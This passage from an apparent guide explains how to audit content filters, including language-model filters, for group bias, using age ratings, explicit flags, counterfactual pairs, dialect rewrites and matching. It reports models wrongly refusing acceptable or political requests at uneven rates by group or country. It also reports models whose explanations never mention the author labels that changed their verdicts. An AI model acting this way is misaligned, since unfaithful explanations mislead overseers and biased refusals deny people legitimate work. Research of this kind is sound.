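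This check does not test the film tags, which came from Wikipedia categories rather than words in the synopses. Correctly finding the word "lesbian" in a comment does not show that American romantic comedies are a fair sample of films about straight people. To validate the tags, people would have to judge a random sample of tagged and untagged films against a written definition of each group.

The agreement figures are also less impressive than they look. Only 1,428 of the 445,293 labelled comments concerned straight people. If agreement means the share of all comments classified correctly, a method that never tagged a comment as being about straight people would have been right 99.7 percent of the time. For disability, the same approach would have scored 98.8 percent, slightly more than the word lists' 98 percent. For a small group, an auditor learns more from the share of tagged works that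 belong to the group and the share of the group's works that were tagged.

### Age ratings

Proebsting and colleagues used age ratings as their reference standard and defined two versions. The stricter one, PG-ok, accepts films rated G or PG and television episodes rated TV-PG or milder. PG-13-ok also accepts PG-13 films and TV-14 episodes. They generally preferred PG-13-ok when combining results, because AI companies require users to be at least 13 years old. They left out unrated works and films and shows from before these rating systems existed.

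An age rating applies to a whole film, but the filter received only a synopsis. A synopsis of a PG-13 film is almost certainly suitable for 13-year-olds, because the film itself is. But a Wikipedia synopsis of a violent R-rated film, which children under 17 may see in a cinema only with an adult, may be harmless. The labels therefore help to identify synopses that a filter wrongly flagged, but they are a poor guide to which ones it should have flagged. PG-13-ok also excludes most films. More than half of the 29,791 films that the Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the major Hollywood studios, had rated by 2018 were rated R, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Famously secretive, MPAA pulls back the curtain on ratings — a little bit* (2018).

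A company's own policy may be stricter than the film industry's. Proebsting and colleagues accept this but think it is useful to know how far a private filter departs from widely shared norms. An auditor who uses age ratings should therefore describe a flag on a PG-13 film as a departure from the rating, because the flag may be correct under the company's own rules.

Film ratings are based on the norms of American parents. A small board of parents rates each film, and according to Yale Alumni Magazine, the Motion Picture Association asks them to rate it the way "a majority of American parents" would. The association's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026) reports a survey of 1,502 parents, 83 percent of whom agreed that the ratings are accurate. Only 31 percent thought PG-13 was appropriate for a film containing the N-word, compared with 43 percent for the F-word.

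That question left out who uses the word and why. If the board shares the majority's view, films in which Black characters use the word casually will tend to get an R, and an audit limited to PG-13 films will leave them out. Black parents made up 10 percent of the sample, which was meant to represent all American parents, so a majority standard gives little weight to what a minority considers acceptable in its own speech.

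### Are film ratings themselves uneven?

The best evidence of uneven ratings concerns studios. In *The Ratings Game*, Waguespack and Sorenson measured films' content with scores from Kids-in-Mind, a website that describes films in detail for parents. They found that, at a given level of content, films distributed by the association's member studios got more lenient ratings than films from independent distributors. Well-connected directors and producers had a similar advantage. According to the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2010), a film with a moderate amount of sex and violence might be twice as likely to get an R if it came from an independent distributor.

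This comparison doesn't directly measure differences by race or sexuality. But if directors from a minority more often work outside the major studios, the board will rate their films more harshly even if it doesn't know or care who made them. The ratings used as the reference standard would then have a disparate impact themselves.

The evidence on gay and lesbian films is weaker. WUPR (2022), a student political review, cites a 2018 comparison of 150 films recommended for queer and questioning teenagers with a list of mainstream films for teenagers. Of the recommended films, 83 percent were rated R or NC-17 (which bars everyone aged 17 or under) or had no rating, compared with 48 percent of the mainstream films. The difference is large, but nearly half of the recommended films were unrated, and a missing rating is not a judgement by the board. Comparing whole lists also cannot show whether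 the board rated the recommended films more harshly or whether they had stronger content.

Even so, an auditor who excludes unrated films, as Proebsting and colleagues did, would lose nearly half of that list before running the filter. Most of the remaining films would be ones whose makers sought a rating, and these may be tamer or more commercial than the excluded films.

Critics of the board also point to individual films. *Love Is Strange*, about two men who have been a couple for decades and lose their home, received an R for its language. *MPAA Continues to Unfairly Target LGBT Films*, from the American Library Association's GLBT Round Table, calls the stated reason a pretext, since many films with adult language get a PG-13 or lower. One disputed case cannot establish a pattern, so a better test would compare the ratings of gay and straight films with similar amounts of swearing, sex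 and violence, much as Waguespack and Sorenson did for films from different studios.

### Explicit flags on songs

Songs have no equivalent of the film board. Fell and colleagues describe the labelling of explicit songs as voluntary and mostly manual, which makes it prone to error and partly subjective. In their collection, 52,000 songs have an explicit label from the streaming service Deezer and 663,000 have a clean one. Another 625,000 have some other status, such as unknown or censored. An auditor who treats every song without an explicit label as clean would wrongly count the unknown ones as acceptable.

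Some genres were heavily overrepresented among the explicit songs. Fell and colleagues also had a program derive a list of 32 words that distinguished explicit songs from clean ones. About half were specific to rap, including "homie", "holla" and "rapper", which are not swear words. This could mean that rap songs contain more explicit material, that labels apply the flag more readily to rap, or both. Finding out would require measuring the content separately from the flag.

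Sticco had GPT-5.1 rate how directly each of 1,259 reggaeton songs described sexual acts or body parts, and compared the ratings with Spotify's explicit flag. Rights-holders, usually labels and distributors, supply the flag to Spotify, and there are no public criteria for it.

| | Flagged on Spotify | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model found explicit sexual content | 167 | 456 | 623 |
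| Model found none | 47 | 589 | 636 |
| Total | 214 | 1,045 | 1,259 |

Only 27 percent of the songs in which the model found explicit sexual content had Spotify's flag. The model found such content in 456 of the 1,045 songs without the flag, or 44 percent. If an auditor treated all songs without Spotify's flag as acceptable, and the filter's policy banned sexual content, many of the filter's correct decisions to flag a song would count as false positives.

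These figures don't prove that Spotify's flags are wrong. Sticco counted any score above zero, so a song with a little explicit content counted the same as one that was entirely explicit. The 47 songs that only Spotify flagged may contain swearing, drugs or violence, which his comparison left out. He adjusted the model's instructions using about ten hand-labelled songs and tested them on five more, which is too few to establish an error rate. He also warns that the model may be biased about dialect, which matters for lyrics full of Caribbean slang.

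The study covers a single genre, so it cannot show whether rights-holders label reggaeton less strictly than rock or rap. An auditor comparing genres would have to repeat the measurement for each one. If unflagged reggaeton contains more sexual material than unflagged rock, a filter that judges both correctly will appear biased against reggaeton.

### Asking people to rate the works

An auditor who trusts neither age ratings nor explicit flags can pay people to judge each work against the filter's policy. The main obstacle is cost. Kaur and colleagues divided 397 Punjabi songs into 2,396 segments of about 30 seconds and gave them to four native speakers. All four rated only 158 of the segments, and one person rated each of the others.

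The annotators agreed more about some kinds of content than others when they labelled the shared segments. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.65 for toxicity overall, 0.84 for profanity and 0.50 for references to gangs. It was about zero for casteism (abuse or discrimination based on caste), mainly because very few segments contained any. Swearing is fairly easy to recognise, more so than a reference to a gang. If one group's songs contain more of these disputed references, the labels for that group will be less reliable.

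Kaur and colleagues counted a segment as toxic when the annotators split two against two. This may suit data for training cautious filters, but in a disparate-impact audit it would remove disputed works from the acceptable set, and a biased filter is most likely to err on those works. It is safer to report the gap both with and without disputed works. The annotators also considered each song's video and audio. A text filter receives only the lyrics, so annotators should judge each song by its lyrics alone.

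The auditor also needs a rule for combining judgements of passages into one judgement of the whole work. Betti and colleagues counted a song as sexist if their classifier labelled any four-line group sexist. This rule excludes more of the longer songs, even when their individual verses are equally mild, so length becomes a confound in the reference standard too.

Annotators should come from both groups and judge works from both groups in mixed order. It is less clear what they should know about a work's origin. Sap and colleagues found that telling annotators about a tweet's dialect made them less likely to call it offensive. An auditor can tell a random half of the annotators where each work comes from and check whether this changes the gap between groups.

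### How a biased standard can hide a biased filter

Suppose two groups have 800 acceptable works each. A filter flags 80 works from group A and 160 from group B, giving false positive rates of 10 and 20 percent and a ratio of 2.0. Now suppose the auditor uses age ratings to decide which works are acceptable, and the raters wrongly gave restrictive ratings to 100 of group B's acceptable works. The auditor therefore excludes those 100 works. If the filter flagged 80 of them, group B is left with 700 works and 80 flags. The same filter now has a measured false positive rate of 11.4 percent for group B, and the ratio falls to 1.14.

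The effect depends on which works the raters get wrong, as the table shows. Group A's rate is 10 percent throughout.

| Error in group B's ratings | Works counted as acceptable | Flagged | False positive rate | Ratio to group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 160 | 20.0% | 2.0 |
| 100 acceptable works excluded, 20 of them flagged | 700 | 140 | 20.0% | 2.0 |
| 100 acceptable works excluded, 80 of them flagged | 700 | 80 | 11.4% | 1.14 |
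| 100 unacceptable works included, 80 of them flagged | 900 | 240 | 26.7% | 2.67 |

In the second row, the raters' mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, so the sample shrinks but the ratio stays the same. The third row is more worrying and quite plausible. If both the raters and the filter penalize a group's slang, or any mention of a gay couple, the raters will exclude the works that would have revealed the filter's bias. The last row shows the opposite mistake, where lenient labels make the filter look more biased than it is. Unflagged songs with sexual content could have this effect.

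An auditor can test for these errors by having people re-rate a random sample of the works that the standard excluded. Suppose the age ratings excluded 300 of group B's works, including the 100 that should have passed. In a random sample of 60, a panel would on average find 20 acceptable works, 16 of which the filter had flagged. Multiplying by five gives an estimate of 100 wrongly excluded works and 80 uncounted flags. Adding these to the 700 works and 80 flags gives 160 flags in 800 works, which restores the rate of 20 percent.

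The auditor should do the same for group A and also re-rate a sample of the works that the standard accepted, to find any it accepted by mistake. The corrected ratio will be imprecise with such small samples, and it can still be wrong if the panel shares the original raters' prejudices.

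## Building pairs by changing one feature of a text

A good reference standard helps an auditor count a filter's wrong flags, but it doesn't explain them. To test whether a particular feature raises the score, the auditor can build a counterfactual pair, two versions of a text that differ only in that feature. For the invented ballad in which a man finds his wife with a rival, the auditor changes "wife" to "husband", adjusts the pronouns and leaves everything else alone. If the score rises from 0.64 to 0.72, length, swearing and plot cannot be the reason, because both versions share them.

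Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, turned this idea into a formal test. A classifier passes if, for every text x and every altered version x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

where f(x) is the score and ε is the largest difference the auditor will tolerate. A toxicity classifier they used as an example failed badly. It rated "Some people are gay" 98 percent likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2 percent.

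Garg and colleagues summarise a dataset by averaging the size of these differences, ignoring their direction. An audit for disparate impact also needs the direction. If a swap raises one text's score by 0.10 and lowers another's by 0.10, the average size is 0.10, but the filter favours neither group overall. A chatbot can give different answers to the same text, so the auditor should also check that its answers differ more between the two versions than between repeats of the same version.

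### Identity words in templates

The simplest pairs come from templates, short sentences with a gap for the name of a group. Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw introduced the method in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), after early toxicity classifiers gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". They suspected the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. If about a tenth of the comments were toxic, as in their test data, then roughly half of those containing "gay" were toxic, and a classifier could easily learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

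Dixon and colleagues wrote harmless templates, such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything", and toxic ones, such as "I hate all [group]". They filled the gaps from a list of 51 identity terms and produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. The template fixes the correct answer in advance, so nobody has to judge the sentences one by one. The researchers could then calculate a false positive rate for each term and add up how far these rates lay from the overall rate:

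false positive equality difference = sum over all terms of |overall rate − rate for the term|

They also tested their explanation by adding passages to the training data. This sum fell by 29 percent when they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to balance the terms that appeared too often in toxic comments. Adding the same number of random passages did not reduce it, so the imbalance was at least part of the cause.

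Templates also work for requests to a chatbot. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, put 41 groups into 800 templates that asked for hostile material, such as an essay arguing that a group should not hold important jobs. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, which have since been superseded. On average, these models refused more often when the target was Mexican than when it was American, Canadian or French, and more often for Jews and Muslims than for Taoists or Christians.

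These gaps say little about over-blocking, because every request was harmful and every refusal was therefore correct. They show that the models protected some groups less than others. An auditor who wants to find wrongly blocked work needs templates for acceptable requests, such as a love song about a Mexican couple and the same song about a French one. (Results of such tests on current filters appear in "Measuring the gap between groups".)

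### The same lyrics under different labels

An auditor can also keep the text the same and change what the reader believes about it. Psychologists did this with song lyrics and human readers long before anyone tested software this way.

*Rap Lyrics as Evidence* (Dunbar, 2017) describes the first of these experiments, which the psychologist Carrie Fried published in 1996. Fried recruited 118 people in public places in a city in the American Southwest. They all read the same lines from "Bad Man's Blunder", a song by the folk group the Kingston Trio in which a man shoots a deputy and flees the next morning. Fried told some readers that it was a folk song by the Kingston Trio, and others that it was either a country song or a rap song by "D.J. Jones". A preliminary test had shown that the lyrics could plausibly be rap or country.

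Readers who thought the song was rap judged it more harshly on every measure. They tended to agree that it was offensive and threatening, while those who thought it was country tended to disagree. Comparing rap with country isolates the effect of genre better than comparing rap with folk, because the folk label also came with a different performer's name.

In 1999 Fried repeated the experiment with 146 people at a shopping mall, using only the rap and country labels. Readers again judged the text more harshly when it was labelled rap, though the effect was significant only among older readers. Fried did not ask readers about their race, and Dunbar notes that both studies contain little information about their participants.

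*The Threatening Nature of “Rap” Music* (Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich, 2016) repeated the test online with American adults. Readers rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with 14 statements about how offensive the lyrics were, whether they should be regulated and whether they described real events. The first experiment reused Fried's lyrics. The second used a fight scene from Johnny Cash's "A Boy Named Sue", after 35 other people had disagreed about its genre, with 12 choosing country, 7 rap, 7 rock and 9 something else.

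In the third experiment, the researchers used "Bad Man's Blunder" again, with two improvements. They showed some readers no genre label, and they told some readers that the songwriter was Black and the rest that the songwriter was white. The table gives the effect of the rap label in standard deviations, a measure of how widely readers' ratings varied. A dash means the researchers found no statistically significant effect.

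| Experiment | People recruited | Overall reaction | Need for regulation | Taken literally | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Bad Man's Blunder" | 126 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.36 | – |
| 2. "A Boy Named Sue" | 244 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | – |
| 3. "Bad Man's Blunder", with songwriter's race | 325 | 0.31 | 0.30 | – | 0.36 |

The effects are modest. In the second experiment, the average overall reaction was 4.69 with the rap label and 4.20 with the country label, both slightly on the favourable side of neutral. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the one who believed the song was rap would judge it more harshly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the label had no effect. The overall effect is more convincing than the effects on offensiveness and literal reading, because it appeared in all three experiments while those results varied.

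In the third experiment, readers rated the song 4.72 when they believed it was rap, 4.10 when they believed it was country and 4.06 when they were given no label. The rap label made judgements harsher, and the country label did not noticeably soften them.

The songwriter's stated race had no detectable effect, whatever the genre. With about 157 readers for each race, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect as large as that of the rap label, but could easily have missed an effect half as large. Readers may also have tried not to appear prejudiced once the researchers mentioned race. In a later experiment, Dunbar and Kubrin (2018), in *Imagining violent criminals*, showed some readers a photograph of the songwriter and again found no difference between Black and white songwriters. But among readers who received no information about race, those who assumed the songwriter was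 Black judged him more negatively than those who assumed he was white. These assumptions were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Rap has a violent reputation and country does not, so any genre with a violent reputation might have produced the effect. To test this, Dunbar and Kubrin included heavy metal in the same experiment. Readers still judged the writer of lyrics labeled rap more negatively than the writer of identical lyrics labeled metal.

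### When changing the label makes no difference

Not every study of this kind found an effect. Ballard, Dodson and Bazzini (1999), in *Genre of music and lyrical content*, gave 160 students either a constructive or an antisocial lyric, labelled as metal, rap, pop or country. The label did not detectably change how likely the students thought the lyrics were to encourage violence, drug use or other bad behaviour. But students who read the antisocial lyric expected it to encourage less critical thinking when it was labelled as rap (3.20 on a seven-point scale) than when it was labelled as country (4.95). With only 20 students for each combination, the study could have missed moderate effects. The results also suggest that the wording of the question matters. A genre label might change a filter's answer to "Is this suitable for teenagers?" but not its answer to "Does this encourage violence?"

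For *Character judgements of rap music fans*, Putter, Miller and colleagues (2026) described a young man to 504 adults and showed them the lyrics of his favourite song, which they labelled rap, metal, pop or electronic dance music, or left without a genre. The label had no detectable effect on how capable of murder or how sexually aggressive he seemed. However, the lyrics were real rap lyrics by a defendant in a murder trial. When asked to name the genre themselves, 64 percent of those who had seen the metal label still called the song rap, as did 77 percent with the dance label and 90 percent with the pop label. Most readers recognised the style and did not accept the changed label, so the experiment could not properly test the effect of changing the genre.

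Label swaps therefore need lyrics that could believably belong to either genre. Much rap could not pass for country, so an auditor may find that a label affects ambiguous lyrics and still not know how much it affects typical ones.

### Repeating the experiment on a language-model filter

A traditional toxicity classifier receives only the lyrics, so a genre label cannot influence it unless someone adds the label to the text. A language model acting as a filter may also receive a song's title, artist, genre or playlist. The auditor should first find out which of these the operator supplies, because a bias that appears only when the model is given the genre does no harm if the operator never supplies it.

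The auditor writes one request containing the content policy, the question and the lyrics, and changes only a line above the lyrics. This line calls the song rap or country, or gives no genre. To test the songwriter's race as well, the auditor also has the line identify the songwriter as Black or white, or give no information about the songwriter. Combining the three genre options with the three songwriter options makes nine versions of each request. With 50 lyrics and ten repeats of each version, the test takes 4,500 requests.

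The design can be more efficient than the human one. Dunbar and colleagues needed separate readers for each label, because anyone who saw the same lyrics twice would have guessed the purpose. A model that starts a new conversation each time, with any memory feature switched off, has no record of the earlier versions. The auditor can therefore compare each song with itself. ("How many works an audit needs" explains how to analyse such paired results.)

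The original lyrics are a poor choice, however. Dunbar and colleagues excluded readers who knew the song, and a large language model's training data almost certainly includes "A Boy Named Sue". The data may also include reports of the experiments, which could allow the model to identify the test. New lyrics, commissioned from songwriters and checked for ambiguity, avoid both problems.

Asking a model why it flagged a song and looking for the word "rap" in the answer is an unreliable way to tell whether genre affected the decision. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) gave six language models texts with labels describing the author, then checked whether the labels changed the verdicts and whether the models mentioned them. On creative writing, none of the models ever mentioned the author's age in its explanation, although the age label had shifted some models' verdicts considerably. Gender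 labels had only small and inconsistent effects. An auditor should therefore compare the decisions themselves and treat the explanations as secondary evidence at best.

### One passage in two dialects

Rewriting a passage in another dialect tests whether dialect affects the filter's decision. The method comes from sociolinguistics, where researchers play recordings in different dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) adapted it to language models by giving them texts in African American English (AAE) and standard English. The models matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical murder cases, they also chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in AAE. The prompts never mentioned race. The results show that dialect alone can change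 a model's judgement, although the study did not test filtering decisions.

The auditor should submit the two versions separately, because a filter normally processes one text at a time and a side-by-side test would exaggerate its bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) used tweets with the same intended meaning in two dialects and found more bias when a model compared the versions directly than when it rated each alone.

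Writing a fair second version is difficult. In AAE, "he be working late" means that he usually works late, so it is a mistranslation of "he is working late tonight". A writer who doesn't speak the dialect may also pile up slang and odd spellings until the text reads like a parody. If the filter then flags it, the auditor cannot tell whether AAE or the bad imitation caused the flag. Spelling needs particular care because Resende and colleagues found that respelling a harmless sentence could raise its toxicity score sharply.

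Language models can help draft pairs. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans rated AAE written by people and by models. The generated text was roughly comparable to the human text on many linguistic measures, and the raters could tell both apart from mainstream American English. But writing plausible AAE is easier than rewriting a given verse without changing its meaning, rhyme or rhythm, so a native speaker still has to check every pair.

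One version of each pair is an original and the other a translation, and translation itself could cause a difference in scores. To balance this effect, the auditor can start half the pairs from African American English (AAE) originals and half from standard English ones. The auditor can also paraphrase some passages within the same dialect to measure how much rewording alone changes the score. If a paraphrase typically moves the score by 0.05, a dialect rewrite that moves it by 0.06 is weak evidence that the filter responds to dialect.

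### One request about different countries

An auditor can test a filter that screens creative requests by sending the same request with the scene set in different places. For *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) wrote 280 requests for pictures of everyday subjects, including 20 on politics. They sent each request in English without naming a country, and then in 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" written in Italian. Google Translate produced the translations, and native speakers corrected them.

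The researchers mainly studied how these systems rewrite users' requests, but they also recorded refusals. In January 2025 they tested DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator, which refused political requests at very different rates.

| Language and place | Refusal rate for political requests |
|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese, mainland China | 72% |
| Traditional Chinese, Taiwan | 66% |
| Ukrainian, Ukraine | 52% |
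| Russian, Russia | 50% |
| English, English-speaking settings | under 17% |

An illustrator working in Chinese on a political story set in Taipei would have faced far more refusals than one working in English on a story set in London. The gap is too large to dismiss, even though each refusal rate is based on only 20 different requests.

The cause of the refusals is less clear, because the language and the place changed together. The filter may have reacted to China, to the Chinese language or to a poor translation, since DALL-E 3 translated requests into English before drawing. Special caution about authoritarian governments would not explain the high refusal rate for Taiwan, a democracy. The English-speaking settings included India, so a setting outside the West was not enough to cause frequent refusals. To separate the explanations, an auditor would send requests about China in English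 and requests about the United States in Chinese. Frequent refusals of the first group would suggest that the filter reacts to the subject, and frequent refusals of the second would suggest that it reacts to the language or its translation.

Newer systems did better than DALL-E 3. In March 2026, Google's Imagen 4 produced a picture for every request. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, tested in April, refused at most 20 percent of requests in any category, and Urman and colleagues found no major skew between places. DALL-E 3's refusals are evidence about an older system, and the newer results show that such a gap between places is avoidable.

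### Checking that only one thing changed

Sometimes a filter should treat two versions differently. Garg and colleagues compare "That's so gay" with "That's so straight". Only the first is a common insult, so a higher score for it may be correct. They call such pairs asymmetric, and reduce the problem by concentrating on texts that people have judged harmless. A harmless sentence usually stays harmless when the group it mentions is changed, but an insult often depends on a stereotype about its target. An audit of acceptable works has the same advantage, though auditors still need to check each pair.

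The auditor should do the following checks before running the filter, because seeing the scores may tempt them to discard inconvenient pairs.

1. Write down the feature to be changed and the features to hold constant, such as plot, length, swearing and spelling.
2. Mix the rewritten passages with real passages from published works, and ask at least three native speakers of the dialect or language how natural each one sounds. Don't tell them which are rewrites. Drop any rewrite that scores clearly below the real passages.
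3. Ask people fluent in both dialects or languages to compare the two versions and mark any change in meaning, tone or strength.
4. Ask a separate panel to judge the versions against the filter's policy. Each rater should see only one version of a pair and should not know the purpose of the study.
5. For a label swap, ask other readers to guess the genre of the unlabelled lyrics, and keep only lyrics on which the guesses are divided.
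6. Publish all the pairs, including the rejected ones, with the reason for each rejection.

If raters in the fourth check judge the AAE version more harshly, the rewrite may have added something offensive, or the raters may share the prejudice the audit is meant to detect. Native speakers can help decide which is more likely. If they find no difference in meaning or strength, the auditor should keep the pair and report the results with and without it.

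### From short pairs to whole works

A word affects a filter's result far more in a five-word sentence than in a novel. A filter that reacts strongly to "gay" in a template may barely react to it in a long chapter, or may flag the chapter because of one scene. Results from templates therefore cannot predict the false positive rate for books or films.

Swapping words throughout a whole work rarely succeeds. A novel about a gay teenager coming out to his parents makes no sense if he is straight. Even in short texts, one change may require another. Garg and colleagues point out that turning a sentence about Christians going to church into one about Jews going to temple takes two changes. If the work is famous, a language model may also recognise the original and react to the alteration. A practical compromise is to change one scene in a little-known work and submit the whole text with and without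 the change.

Paired tests can also miss a burden on a group. A filter that flags slang common in rap could pass every template test that swaps "Black" and "white" and still block more songs by Black artists. Conversely, a filter that reacts to an identity word will cause little harm to a group whose songs seldom contain it. To learn how a filter treats existing works, an auditor has to compare different ones.

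## Matching different works that resemble each other

An auditor's comparison of matched works, such as hip-hop songs and similar country songs, is not an experiment, because nobody can assign finished songs to a genre at random. The result therefore does not show what would have happened if a rapper had written country. In *Matching with Text Data*, Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2018) argue that matching is still useful in such cases because it gives a clearly defined comparison of similar items.

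Take an invented audit with 400 hip-hop and 600 country songs from the Billboard Hot 100, all of which a panel has judged acceptable. All figures about these songs are illustrative. The auditor records each song's release year, highest chart position, length in words, main theme and number of narrated violent acts. Length and violence can affect a filter directly. Slang and subject matter change over the years, and a language model is more likely to recognise a big hit. ("Separating vocabulary from group" discusses whether to match on swear words and dialect as well.)

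As with counterfactual pairs, the auditor should finalize the pairs before seeing any of the filter's flags. In *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, Stuart (2010) recommends this order for matching in general.

### Exact matches and bands

The simplest rule accepts a pair only if the two songs agree on every feature. Written as a distance between song i and song j, it is:

D(i, j) = 0 if all features are equal, and ∞ otherwise

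Groups of 400 and 600 songs form 240,000 possible pairs. If the songs were spread evenly over 30 years and 100 chart positions, only about 80 pairs would share both a year and a position, and probably none of those would also have the same number of words. Exact matching generally has this problem. Stuart cites a 1947 study that started with groups of 671 and 523 and found only 23 pairs that agreed on six categories. Matching on the lyrics themselves is harder, and the review *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) calls exact matches on text nearly impossible to obtain.

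The auditor can relax the rule by sorting each feature into bands and accepting any pair of songs that fall in the same bands. Statisticians call this coarsened exact matching. Six five-year periods, three ranges of chart position, four bands of length, five themes and three levels of violence make 1,080 combinations, which is more than the number of songs, so many songs will still have no match. Wider bands produce more pairs, but the songs in each pair are less alike.

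Bands also allow some distant matches while excluding closer ones. If one band runs from 300 to 449 words, a hip-hop song of 449 words can be paired with a country song of 301, but a hip-hop song of 299 words cannot. Hip-hop songs are longer on average in this sample, so within most bands the hip-hop song will tend to be the longer of the pair. The differences therefore do not cancel out, and length remains a confound.

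### Propensity scores

A propensity score reduces all the features to one number, the estimated probability that a song with those features is hip-hop. The auditor usually estimates it with logistic regression. In the invented audit, each pair must have the same theme, and the score covers the other four features:

log(e ÷ (1 − e)) = b₀ + b₁ × year + b₂ × chart position + b₃ × length + b₄ × violent acts

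Here e is the propensity score, and the regression chooses the values of b that best predict genre. The left-hand side is the logit of e. The distance between two songs is the difference between their logits:

D(i, j) = |logit(eᵢ) − logit(eⱼ)|

The auditor also sets a caliper, the largest distance allowed between the two works in a pair. According to Stuart, a common choice is a quarter of the standard deviation of the logits.

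Among songs with the same true score, the features have the same distribution in both genres, so the groups are comparable overall. But two paired songs can still be very different. A long, peaceful song and a short, violent one may both have a score of 0.5. *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching* (Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen, 2020) gives the example of social media posts about protests and posts about pornography, which a propensity score might pair because censors are equally likely to remove them.

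When researchers match on propensity scores, discarding the worst pairs at first improves the balance between the groups. Once the remaining scores are nearly equal, however, the method discards pairs almost at random, and *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching* (King and Nielsen, 2019) shows that this makes the groups less alike again. Wan (2024) replies in *Propensity Score Matching* that these late differences arise by chance and are equally likely to favour either group, so they average to zero over many samples. He attributes the bias that King and Nielsen reported to their assumption that researchers try many statistical models and report the largest estimate.

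Wan is right that chance differences do not bias the method on average, but an auditor usually has only one sample, and a chance difference in it can still distort the result. It makes sense to stop tightening the caliper once the groups are balanced, and to decide on the analysis before seeing which works the filter flagged.

The auditor can also use the score only to rule out poor candidates, and then choose among the rest by the features that matter most. With z standing for a song's length and number of violent acts, the distance becomes:

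D(i, j) = (zᵢ − zⱼ)′ Σ⁻¹ (zᵢ − zⱼ) if the logits differ by no more than the caliper, and ∞ otherwise

The Mahalanobis distance puts words and violent acts on a common scale by dividing by Σ, a table of how much the two features vary and how much they vary together. Stuart says this distance can work quite well with fewer than eight features.

Long, violent country songs are scarce, so several hip-hop songs will have the same closest match. A program that pairs songs one at a time may give that match to the first song in the list, even if a later song has worse alternatives. Optimal matching avoids this by minimising the total distance over all pairs. The auditor could also use a country song more than once, but then a single murder ballad might be matched to 20 rap tracks, and the result would depend heavily on how the filter scored that ballad.

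### Matching on the lyrics

Five features leave out much of what a filter reads. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. To compare the embeddings u and v of two songs, auditors commonly use the cosine distance:

D(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The distance between two songs is 0 when their lists of numbers point in the same direction, and it grows as the directions diverge. An auditor could pair each hip-hop song with the country song at the smallest distance.

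Matching works by their embeddings controls only for what the embeddings preserve. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) studies this for texts that are mixtures of topics, where a topic is a set of words that tend to occur together. Under that assumption, controlling for an embedding built by averaging word embeddings is equivalent to controlling for the text's mixture of topics. This removes confounding only if the topics capture the confound. Two songs about a shooting, one told by the killer and the other by the victim's mother, could have much the same topics.

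An embedding can also preserve too much. Lyrics usually reveal their genre, so hip-hop songs may lie close to other hip-hop songs and far from all country songs, including those with similar plots. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, prove a limit on how much overlap can remain. If R is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when predicting the group from the embedding, then for any α between 0 and 0.5:

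share of texts with a propensity score between α and 1 − α ≤ R ÷ α

Suppose a classifier given the embeddings mistakes the genre of only 2 percent of new songs. R, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve from the embeddings, is then at most about 0.02, so at most 0.02 ÷ 0.1 = 20 percent of the songs can have a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9. For the other songs, the embedding nearly determines the genre, and good matches are rare. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) describes the same problem with text, where groups that overlap well on the true confounders can look separate when researchers condition on the full text.

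Neubrander and colleagues recommend removing the words that define the group before computing the embedding. They warn against erasing everything that predicts the group, because confounds also predict it. Their guarantee applies most directly when a known list of words defines the group, as with positive and negative reviews. Genre has no such list, so even if an auditor deletes "rapper" and "honky-tonk", other words will still indicate the genre.

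Roberts and colleagues combine two of these approaches, matching texts on both their topics and how strongly their individual words predict the group. To test the method, they took 3,201 real articles on international relations, invented an effect of −0.2 and let the articles' use of quantitative methods confound it. They did not tell the matching program which articles were quantitative. Without matching, the estimate was off by 0.113 on average. Matching on topics alone reduced the error to 0.034, and the combined method reduced it to 0.022. But the combined method's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 83 percent of the time, so an auditor who uses it should expect the intervals to understate the uncertainty.

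### Testing matches on human readers

Readers can judge whether two texts are alike more easily than they can interpret a numerical distance of 0.3 between them. Mozer and colleagues therefore used readers' judgments to compare 130 matching methods. They applied each method to 1,796 articles from Fox News and 1,565 from CNN, published between January 2014 and May 2015. Thirteen methods found no pairs, and the others together produced 30,647 different pairs.

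The researchers then selected 505 pairs, including 50 that no method had matched, as a baseline. Between six and eleven people rated each pair from 0 (unrelated articles) to 10 (articles about exactly the same event). The table shows three of the methods.

| Method | Pairs found | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 topics, two bands for each | 1,605 | 1.41 |
| 30 topics, three bands for each | 50 | 5.69 |
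| Cosine distance between weighted word counts | 582 | 7.06 |

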